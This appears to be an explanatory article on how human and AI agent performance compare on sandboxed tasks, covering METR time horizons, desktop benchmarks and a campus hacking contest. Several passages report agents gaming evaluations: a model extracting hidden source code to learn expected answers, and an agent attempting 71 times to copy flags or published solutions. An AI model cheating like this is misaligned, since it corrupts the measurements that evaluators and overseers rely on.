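# Where Humans and AI Agents Fail on the Same Sandboxed Tasks

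## What it means for a person and an agent to attempt the same task

Researchers often measure how capable AI agents are by giving people and agents the same task in the same test environment and comparing the results. The task may be to fix a bug, break into a practice server or fill in a spreadsheet. The human results are the standard for judging the agent. If a task takes a professional four hours, an agent that completes it has done the equivalent of four hours of skilled work.

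People and agents often get stuck in different places. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on everyday computer tasks across several operating systems, and the task writers tried to even out the number of steps a person would need on each. People completed 74.6% of the Linux tasks and 75.2% of those on iOS, Apple's phone system. Google's model Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% on Linux and 18.8% on iOS. The two sets had nearly the same human difficulty (how hard a task is for people, by their time or success rate) but very different agent difficulty (how hard it is for a stated set of agents). Transfer, the degree to which human difficulty predicts agent difficulty, was therefore low here.

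### Agents, scaffolds and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action until it stops or its budget runs out. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews tests of models on hacking challenges, found that in every benchmark, adding an agent scaffold made more difference than moving up a model generation. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

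The sandbox is the isolated computer environment, often a virtual machine, where the attempt takes place. Isolation is partly a safety measure. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worries mainly about agents accidentally damaging its infrastructure, though it also tests whether agents can break out on purpose. Isolation also makes attempts repeatable. Shen and colleagues reset each machine to a clean state, load the files and accounts the task needs, and let the agent work. A program then inspects what the agent left behind, such as a saved document or the contents of a shopping cart, so a document that looks right on screen but was never saved counts as a failure.

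Many agents work through a command line, where everything is text. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to write the next command. *TerminalWorld* (2026) describes such agents chaining many commands and tools into long workflows. The scaffold can be simple. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave most of their models little more than Python, Bash and a way to keep the history short enough for the model to read. Working in text suits language models, since error messages often explain what went wrong.

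Working through screenshots is more roundabout. In the loop that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes, the model receives an image of the screen and returns an action with a position, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The scaffold performs the click on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, and sends the model a new screenshot. Several steps can go wrong. The model has to turn "the Save button" into coordinates. If the scaffold shrinks the screenshots, it must scale those coordinates back up, or the clicks will miss. The model also has to check whether the click worked, and Anthropic warns that its Claude models sometimes assume an action succeeded without checking. Anthropic also describes dropdown menus and scrollbars as tricky and suggests using keyboard shortcuts instead.

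Some scaffolds also give the model an accessibility tree, the list of on-screen buttons and fields that an operating system keeps for screen readers. The tree saves the model much of the work of finding things in an image, but many applications provide only part of it or none at all.

### How people set the difficulty

Evaluators call a recorded human attempt at a task a human baseline. The most common measure from a baseline is human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. Kwa and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit evaluator METR, timed professionals on software tasks and used the times to express each agent's ability as a time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human time puts tasks on a single scale from seconds to days, but it doesn't distinguish tasks that are long because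 they are hard from tasks that are long because they are tedious. Tasks with more steps also don't always take longer. In the human trials of Shen and colleagues, the Mac tasks took the most steps, about 89 on average, and the least time.

Success rate, the share of people who finish, works better for puzzles that a person either solves or doesn't. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges in attacking AI systems, includes one that only 6% of human participants solved. Three models of the time solved it, one in under a minute. But success rates depend heavily on who takes part. If many entrants try a challenge casually and give up, it will look harder than it is.

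In a capture-the-flag hacking contest, teams attack deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings of text, and the organisers record when a team first solves each challenge. *Cybench* (2024) used these first solve times to rate the difficulty of 40 challenges, the hardest of which took 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, agents built on 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o solved no challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Agents have since passed that limit. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* cites an evaluation in which the most capable models solve nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges. First solve time is a biased measure because it records only the fastest team. A typical team would need longer and might never finish.

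When nobody has attempted a task, an expert can estimate its difficulty for people. For each task in one of its cybersecurity suites, AISI estimates the time an expert would probably need, and it sorts tasks into levels by the skill and experience a person would require. Such estimates are common, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) marks for each benchmark whether people attempted every task, the human data are partial or approximate, or the durations are only estimates. Estimates are easy to make, but they reflect the expert's sense of what is hard, and few experts would think to list "click the button" as a step.

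Tests of dangerous capabilities rely on these measures because a score alone doesn't show how capable a model is. Kwa and colleagues note that many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do. A 60% pass rate on a set of hacking tasks doesn't help much with that choice unless they know how hard the tasks were. It is far more informative to know that a model has completed a task that typically requires more than ten years of experience, which AISI reported happened for the first time in 2025. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors, since AI fails at some tasks people do quickly and easily completes others they find hard, but it still uses them because they give a measure of autonomy that it can track over time.

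### The result and the failure point

A task-level result records whether the attempt succeeded, or gives a partial score for the checkpoints it reached. A failure point is the step at which the attempt stopped making progress or went wrong beyond repair. The two can lead to quite different conclusions about the same agent.

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. One is an easy click, and another is hard for people, such as tricky reasoning. The agent succeeds at the click 30% of the time and at each of the other steps 98% of the time. A person succeeds at the hard step 40% of the time and at each of the other steps 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and each allows one try, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the ten success rates.

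| Who attempts the task | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.98⁹ × 0.30 | about 25% |
| Agent with the click repaired | 0.98¹⁰ | about 82% |
| Person | 0.99⁹ × 0.40 | about 37% |

The agent is far better than the person at the hard step but usually fails at the click, so it finishes the task 25% of the time, compared with 37% for the person. Those two totals alone would make it look like a slightly weaker version of the person. If the click were fixed, perhaps by switching to a keyboard shortcut, the agent would finish more than twice as often as the person without reasoning any better. If the task stood for a step in a cyberattack, an evaluator who took 25% as a measure of the agent's skill would leave very little margin of safety.

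Cognitive scientists use the term "auxiliary task demands" for things like the click, which a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites evidence that such demands can mask a model's abilities.

Partial scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. The same agent would end most attempts with credit for one step out of ten if the click came second, and for eight if it came ninth. Retries would also change the score. An agent that noticed its missed clicks and had three tries at them would get past that step about 66% of the time and finish the task about 55% of the time.

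Agents sometimes make mistakes and then recover, so *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one of its cases, an agent had trouble with a web-browsing tool and recovered by switching to a file-reading tool. The run later failed because the agent had made up a file path, so that error was the failure point, not the earlier browsing trouble. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) offers a stricter test, which replaces a single action with the ideal one, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the failed attempt now succeeds. The decisive step is the earliest one whose replacement makes the attempt succeed. This test requires somebody to know the ideal action, and it finds nothing when an attempt needed two separate repairs.

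Annotating failed runs is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent at least 20 minutes on each failed run, and 62.5 hours on 170 of them. That may be one reason so many comparisons report only the task-level result.

### How "the same task" can still differ

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people work under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is more resigned. It asks evaluators to state who the human participants were, how they were recruited and where their test differed from the AI's. Some difference nearly always remains, and each comparison in the sections that follow needs checking against this list:

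- Tools. An agent with a command line can rename a hundred files at once, while a person with only a file manager clicks through them. The restriction can also fall on the agent: Shen and colleagues barred their desktop agents from shell commands.
- Display. A person watches the screen continuously. An agent that works from screenshots gets a still image after each action and can miss whatever happens in between. A missing display, which comes up in the hacking contest below, is an environment fault: the test set-up causes the failure, and it tells us nothing about the agent's skill.
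- Time or step budget. Evaluators often limit people by the hour and agents by the number of steps. Shen and colleagues allowed agents 300 steps on most tasks; people needed about 68 on average, and a little over three minutes.
- Prior knowledge. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a program's own maintainers to fix the same problems, Kwa and colleagues found. An agent, for its part, may have met a public task or its solution in training.
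- Pay. A contractor may earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another, which the pay scheme behind METR's baselines encouraged. An agent has no such reason to quit.
- Outside help. People may have teammates, a search engine or an AI assistant. Agents may have an operator who restarts them, or hints of the kind that *Cybench* supplied in some of its runs by splitting a challenge into smaller questions.
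- How failed attempts are counted. An evaluator can drop them, count them as failures, or treat a person's failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than four hours. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, acknowledges that this last treatment would have made its tasks longer.

How attempts are counted can affect the result more than anything else. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold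 for AI self-improvement.

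## Software tasks timed on skilled people

METR's software tasks provide the strongest case for measuring agents by how hard tasks are for people. METR timed people on most of these tasks, and the longer a task took people, the less often agents completed it. However, the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated.

### The people and their tasks

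Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, called Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, which covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take eight hours.

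A one-minute task might be looking up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

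The people who attempted the HCAST tasks were contractors, mostly graduates of highly ranked universities, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR employees did the one-step tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

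The human time for an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no successful human attempt. They rated all the RE-Bench problems at eight hours, and an agent passed if it matched people's average score after about eight hours.

The contractors started each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, compares them to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable outsider two hours.

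### From human times to a time horizon

Each agent typically attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's human time, and h and β are fitted to the data. The 50% time horizon is h, since the bracket is zero and p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR puts the average β in the 2025 data at roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

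For an agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, the formula gives these chances:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The agent's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio across models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest 80% horizon of the models they tested, completed about 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and about half of those that take 59 minutes.

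An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern more widely. An agent's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have done so only about 60% of the time.

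An agent might complete half of all one-hour tasks because it runs a small risk of a fatal error every minute, or because half of those tasks contain a step it can't do. Two such agents could have the same horizon, but a retry would help the first far more. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's records of individual runs, reports that repeated runs, unlike horizon curves, identify the risk of failure within a task.

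Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, which also affects the 80% figures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis by the statistician Jonas Moss, argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but unusually hard tasks lower an agent's reliability more than unusually easy ones raise it.

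### How well human time predicted success

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of the time humans took. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success (R² = 0.83), a strong relationship for a measure that uses no information about the agents.

They also point out that the correlation between human time and average success, 0.91, was higher than the average correlation between one model's results and another's, 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates human time's advantage, since averaging over many models removes noise that remains when two single models are compared. How much better or worse each agent did than its horizon predicted still had a correlation of 0.40 between agents, which means that different agents tended to find the same tasks unexpectedly hard.

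The wide range of task lengths also strengthened the relationship between human time and agent failure. The tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would distinguish picking a file from writing graphics code. Within a single collection the relationship is weaker. A LessWrong commenter, chelsea 1, calculated an R² of 0.48 for HCAST alone and 0.27 for the one-step tasks. The figure for RE-Bench was 0.01, but its tasks all take about eight hours, so human time hardly varied. Human time is a good guide to the difference in difficulty between tasks that take minutes and tasks that take hours, but a much rougher guide to which of two half-hour tasks an agent will fail.

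The clearest failures on short tasks came at about one minute, where the tasks change from one-step questions to HCAST. GPT-3 answered some of the questions but scored zero on HCAST, which includes Wikipedia lookups that take a person only about a minute. The questions tested whether a model knew something, whereas a lookup also required it to take actions and use the results. Newer models got past this point, but Kwa and colleagues still saw a jump in their success rates there.

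Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what went wrong, and gave each run one main cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4, from 2023, often repeated commands that had failed, sometimes many times. OpenAI's later model o1 rarely did this. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer without checking it, often before it had looked at all the relevant files. Part of this change may be because o1 solved many of the tasks GPT-4 failed, so its remaining failures were on harder tasks. But repeating a failed command and skipping a final check have little to do with how long a task takes a person.

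### Messy tasks

Agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been told they needed. To test whether this was a general pattern, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". A task got one point for each kind it had, such as involving a novel situation, using up a limited resource or requiring real-time coordination.

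Agents did worse on messy tasks than the human times predicted. Each additional point on the messiness rating was associated with a drop of roughly 8.1% in average success. The ratings explained about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after accounting for how long the tasks took people.

The tasks were still tidier than ordinary work. They scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but they were improving on both about as fast. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half.

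### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount, so going from two minutes to four should add as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's larger collection of 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. They treated agents as the students and tasks as the questions. They then related each task's difficulty to its human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others.

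The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR had assumed, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For agents, a task that took people 25 minutes was typically little harder than one that took them 3 minutes. An agent whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

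One possible explanation is that people spend much of their time in this range typing and looking things up. METR notes that agents often write code in one go, while people write it piece by piece, and that agents need to look up fewer things. If so, a longer script might take a person another 20 minutes without adding a step at which an agent is likely to fail.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of similar tasks and tested them on others. On average, the curves that allowed for the flat stretch predicted results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of those, the new horizon fell outside METR's published 95% confidence interval. For the strongest AI models, the two methods gave almost the same horizon, so allowing for the flat stretch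 changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own model's ability scores, which they had not yet converted into human time. After they rescaled the scores, the two sets were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore accurately show which agents are more capable, and by how much, even where a horizon of "30 minutes" poorly describes what they can do.

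They see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the collection, and the newest agents are approaching those lengths. It may not hold in other kinds of work either. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time and agent success were only weakly related. Results from OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop workflows covered in a later section, also conflict with the horizon result. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

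### When people fail

People failed many of these tasks as well. Kwa and colleagues based their human completion times on 286 successful attempts out of about 460 at HCAST tasks. They excluded the rest because the person failed or because of some other problem, such as the use of AI tools that the rules didn't allow.

Averaging only the successful times makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, after one, two and four hours, and the other two give up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, but only two of the five had finished by then, and the median person took four. The people who finish tend to be faster, and more of the slower people drop out as tasks get harder. An agent's horizon is measured in human time, so understating task times also understates the horizon.

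METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The alternative is survival analysis, which treats the length of a failed attempt as a minimum time for the task. This works well if people give up for reasons unrelated to how close they were to finishing, but less well if someone finishes quickly and submits a careless wrong answer.

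ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed attempts included and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. A ten-hour horizon, for example, would become about 13 to 15 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because lengthening all the horizons by a similar proportion raises the whole trend without making it steeper.

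ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would have been growing faster than the chart shows. Other errors run in the opposite direction. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than its contractors, and so would people who already knew the code. Timing either group would have given shorter task lengths, and so shorter horizons. The 28% to 47% is the effect of a single choice, and nobody should simply add it to METR's published figures.

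Another proposal fits a success curve to people as well as to the agent, and replaces the 50% standard with the task length up to which the agent is more reliable than they are. Suppose people succeed half the time on one-hour tasks and their β is 0.4, so their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks but has a β of 0.6. The two curves cross at eight hours, where both succeed 23% of the time. The agent is more likely to succeed on any shorter task, even though its 50% horizon is only two hours.

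The comparison is appealing because people don't complete every long task either, and it seems odd to hold only the agent to a fixed standard. But its result depends heavily on the human curve. If the people's β were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the crossing would move from eight hours to 64. METR's pay scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon hard tasks, which would make the human curve fall too fast and make the agent look closer to human reliability than it is. The proposal would need better data on human failures than METR set out to collect.

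### Code that passed its tests but couldn't be merged

For all of these results, a program checked whether each attempt succeeded. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* examined what such a program misses. METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose maintainers had completed them in 20 minutes to four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. It gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the maintainers' tests on the agent's code. The agent didn't see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original human solution online.

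The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), roughly in line with the model's one-hour horizon. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that a maintainer could not have merged any of them into the project without substantial extra work.

Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One also had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests hadn't caught.

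METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing submissions mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the whole job had taken a maintainer. The estimates are rough, and the maintainers didn't make them. Still, they suggest that the agent had less to do to pass than the maintainers did. The maintainers' time included writing documentation and tests, and the agent could pass without doing either properly. If an evaluator gives the agent credit for a 1.3-hour task, part of that credit is for work it left undone.

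Few programmers would call documentation or formatting the hard part of the job, yet these steps kept the agent from finishing. METR points out that each problem might be easy to fix, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation, but a submission has to get everything right at once. The flat stretch showed the opposite pattern, since tasks that took people longer there were not much harder for agents.

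The result comes from one model, now much surpassed, in a simple scaffold, and the two projects have stricter standards than many others. The problem persisted to some extent in later models. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an April news summary, reports that maintainers rejected about half of the submissions that passed SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, for poor code quality or breaking project conventions.

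### The newest horizons and the judgment tasks

Agents then began to get too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger collection in January, included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR staff member, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

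In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

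At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months, or a little more than threefold growth per year. The growth rate is easier to trust than the exact length of the newest horizons, because an error that affects all the human times equally wouldn't change the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it, and human times are hardest to measure at the task lengths the newest agents can handle, because paying several experts to spend a week on the same task is expensive and some of them will fail.

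The update also included tasks in AI research that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

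Newsroom America connects the gap to training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, so they were the kind of work this training suits best. A model that can finish a week of such work may still be unable to design one test that an experienced evaluator would want to use, and its horizon would not show this.

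## A hacking contest with human teams and agents on the same challenges

METR paid people to attempt its tasks one at a time. A hacking contest produces human results more cheaply, since dozens of teams attempt the same problems within the same time limit and the scoreboard records who solved what. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), from IBM and the American university William & Mary, compared people with AI agents in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They ran a 24-hour contest on campus and gave the agents the same challenges.

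### The contest and the agents

Capture-the-flag contests usually give every team the same challenges. Some come with files to examine and others with a service to attack, and a team earns a challenge's points by submitting its hidden string, or flag. Teams get no partial credit, so a team that has worked out everything except the last step scores zero, the same as a team that never started.

The campus contest had 17 challenges worth 7,700 points: nine easy at 300 points each, six medium at 500 and two hard at 1,000. They covered forensics (recovering hidden or damaged data), cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacks on websites, plus a mixed group that included coding, hardware and searches of public information. Most were slightly harder than those in a typical university contest, and two or three were close to the level of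 DEF CON, a contest for experts.

The organisers wrote all the challenges for the event, so no model could have seen the solutions in training, which is an advantage over tests that reuse old challenges. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of the problems in an older collection but only 6.3% of those in five live contests. The live challenges may have been harder, but when the researchers let one agent search the web, its success rate on the old collection nearly doubled, and its logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or look up a published solution.

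Tang and colleagues tested four scaffolds, each with three of Anthropic's models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5), for a total of 12 configurations. One scaffold was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Two came from capture-the-flag research projects, *Cybench* and a project at New York University (NYU). The fourth was a proprietary security agent that had done well in an earlier contest for AI. Each configuration had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a higher spending limit each time.

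The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 12 of the 17 challenges and scoring 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, level with the third-place team. Tang and colleagues report that the best run took roughly four hours, but the average times in their results add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17 challenges. The four hours may exclude most of the time spent on failed challenges. The run cost about $95, more than half of it for the mixed group, where the agent solved two of the five challenges.

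Changing an agent's scaffold could reduce the number of challenges it solved as much as changing its model. With the proprietary scaffold, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 3.5 cut the number from 12 to three. Keeping Sonnet 4.5 but switching to *Cybench*'s scaffold also cut it to three. On the two web challenges, for example, the proprietary agent solved both with Sonnet 4.5, while the NYU agent solved neither, largely because its network tool couldn't handle interactive web sessions.

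### Solve rates by category

Tang and colleagues report that agents beat people in every category except reverse engineering. But the gaps they give are too large because they add up the gaps for the individual challenges in each category instead of averaging them. Adding them gives agents a lead of 55.6 percentage points on the five mixed challenges, whereas the average lead is 11 points. The averages below come from the solve rates for individual challenges. The human rates correspond to shares of 43 teams, and the agent rates to shares of the 12 configurations.

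| Category | Human teams | All 12 configurations | Gap (points) | The four with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics (4 challenges) | 33% | 44% | +11 | 56% |
| Cryptography (3) | 47% | 50% | +3 | 75% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 20% | 17% | −3 | 42% |
| Web (2) | 7% | 21% | +14 | 38% |
| Mixed (5) | 17% | 28% | +11 | 35% |
| All (17) | 25% | 33% | +8 | 49% |

The human lead in reverse engineering is very thin. Across twelve configurations and three challenges, agents achieved six of 36 possible solves, and two more would have put them ahead. The lead also depends on counting the weaker models, since agents using Sonnet 4.5 solved reverse-engineering challenges at twice the human rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that the category "favors human expertise", but the results from their best model don't support this.

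Nearly all of the agents' lead in the mixed group comes from one logic challenge, which 44% of the human teams and 92% of the agent configurations solved. On the other four challenges, the average solve rate was about 10% for human teams and 13% for agents.

In cryptography, teams and agents had similar average success rates, but two challenges showed large gaps in opposite directions. On one, 51% of the teams and 75% of the agent configurations succeeded. On the other, 63% of the teams but only 33% of the configurations did, which made it the easiest cryptography challenge for people and the hardest for agents. Some of the agents' failures came from the *Cybench* scaffold, which failed every cryptography challenge with every model. But all nine configurations that used other scaffolds solved the first of these two challenges, while only four of them solved the second, and Tang and colleagues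 don't explain why.

They say that challenges that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for agents. This is true of some individual challenges, but on the whole the two sides found the same ones hard. Across all 17, the correlation between human and agent solve rates is 0.84, not far below the 0.91 that Kwa and colleagues found between human time and agents' average success. The best agent solved 12 challenges, the same 12 that at least two human teams solved. Of the five it failed, three were solved by no team and the other two by one team each.

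The organisers' difficulty labels were less predictive. The organisers put one of those five challenges in the easy tier, but at most one of the 43 teams solved it.

### People with an AI assistant

The human rates include work done with AI help. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and received accounts for a chat assistant with the same three Claude models that the agents used. The most common strategy was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, people typically ran it and pasted back the output within about 23 seconds, which is work that an agent's scaffold does automatically. They rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions.

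How hard the challenges were for the human teams therefore partly reflects how hard they were for Claude, which probably raised the correlation of 0.84. The correlation might have been lower if people had competed without AI help.

The agent finished second, but many of the teams it beat had access to the same model, so its rank is only partly a comparison with people working without AI. Tang and colleagues argue that people often limited the assistant's results by giving it vague prompts and too little context. Participants with little experience of AI got worse results from it, while those who knew the subject could steer it with their own hypotheses and details of what they had seen on their machines.

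The contestants were mostly beginners as well. Of the 41, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The human rates count every team, including any that never tried a particular challenge, whereas every agent configuration tried all 17 challenges. When only 9% of teams solved a web challenge, some of the others may have run out of time or chosen to work on something else. The agents had another small advantage because the researchers tried six versions of the prompt for Claude Code and reported the results of the best one.

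In a much larger contest, teams with AI agents had a smaller advantage over human-only teams among the top performers than across the whole field. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. The teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate across the whole field but 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with agents solved 32. With eight times as many entrants, the human-only side was more likely to include one exceptional team, but the smaller gap among the top 5% doesn't depend on a single team.

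AI entrants have found it harder to place well in expert contests. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the final of Codegate 2026, an international contest held in Seoul in July. This result is compatible with second place in a campus contest, but either ranking is weak evidence of an agent's skill without a description of the other competitors.

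### The program that needed a display

One reverse-engineering challenge was a Linux program with a graphical window. It revealed the flag if the user entered the correct password.

*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to investigate such a program. Static analysis examines the code without running it, and dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. The proprietary agent began by trying to run the program. Its sandbox had only a command line, so the window had no display to open on, and the program failed to start. The agent spent the rest of its budget trying to fix this and made no progress on the password.

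The agent's developers later retried the five challenges it had failed, using what Tang and colleagues call pair hacking. The agent does most of the work, while a person watches and occasionally steps in. With this help, the agent solved two more challenges, including the one with the window.

The person, who had experience of reverse engineering, stepped in three times on that challenge:

- The person stopped the attempts to run the program and directed the agent to static analysis.
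- A firewall had kept the agent from downloading a public word list that it needed, so the person supplied the file.
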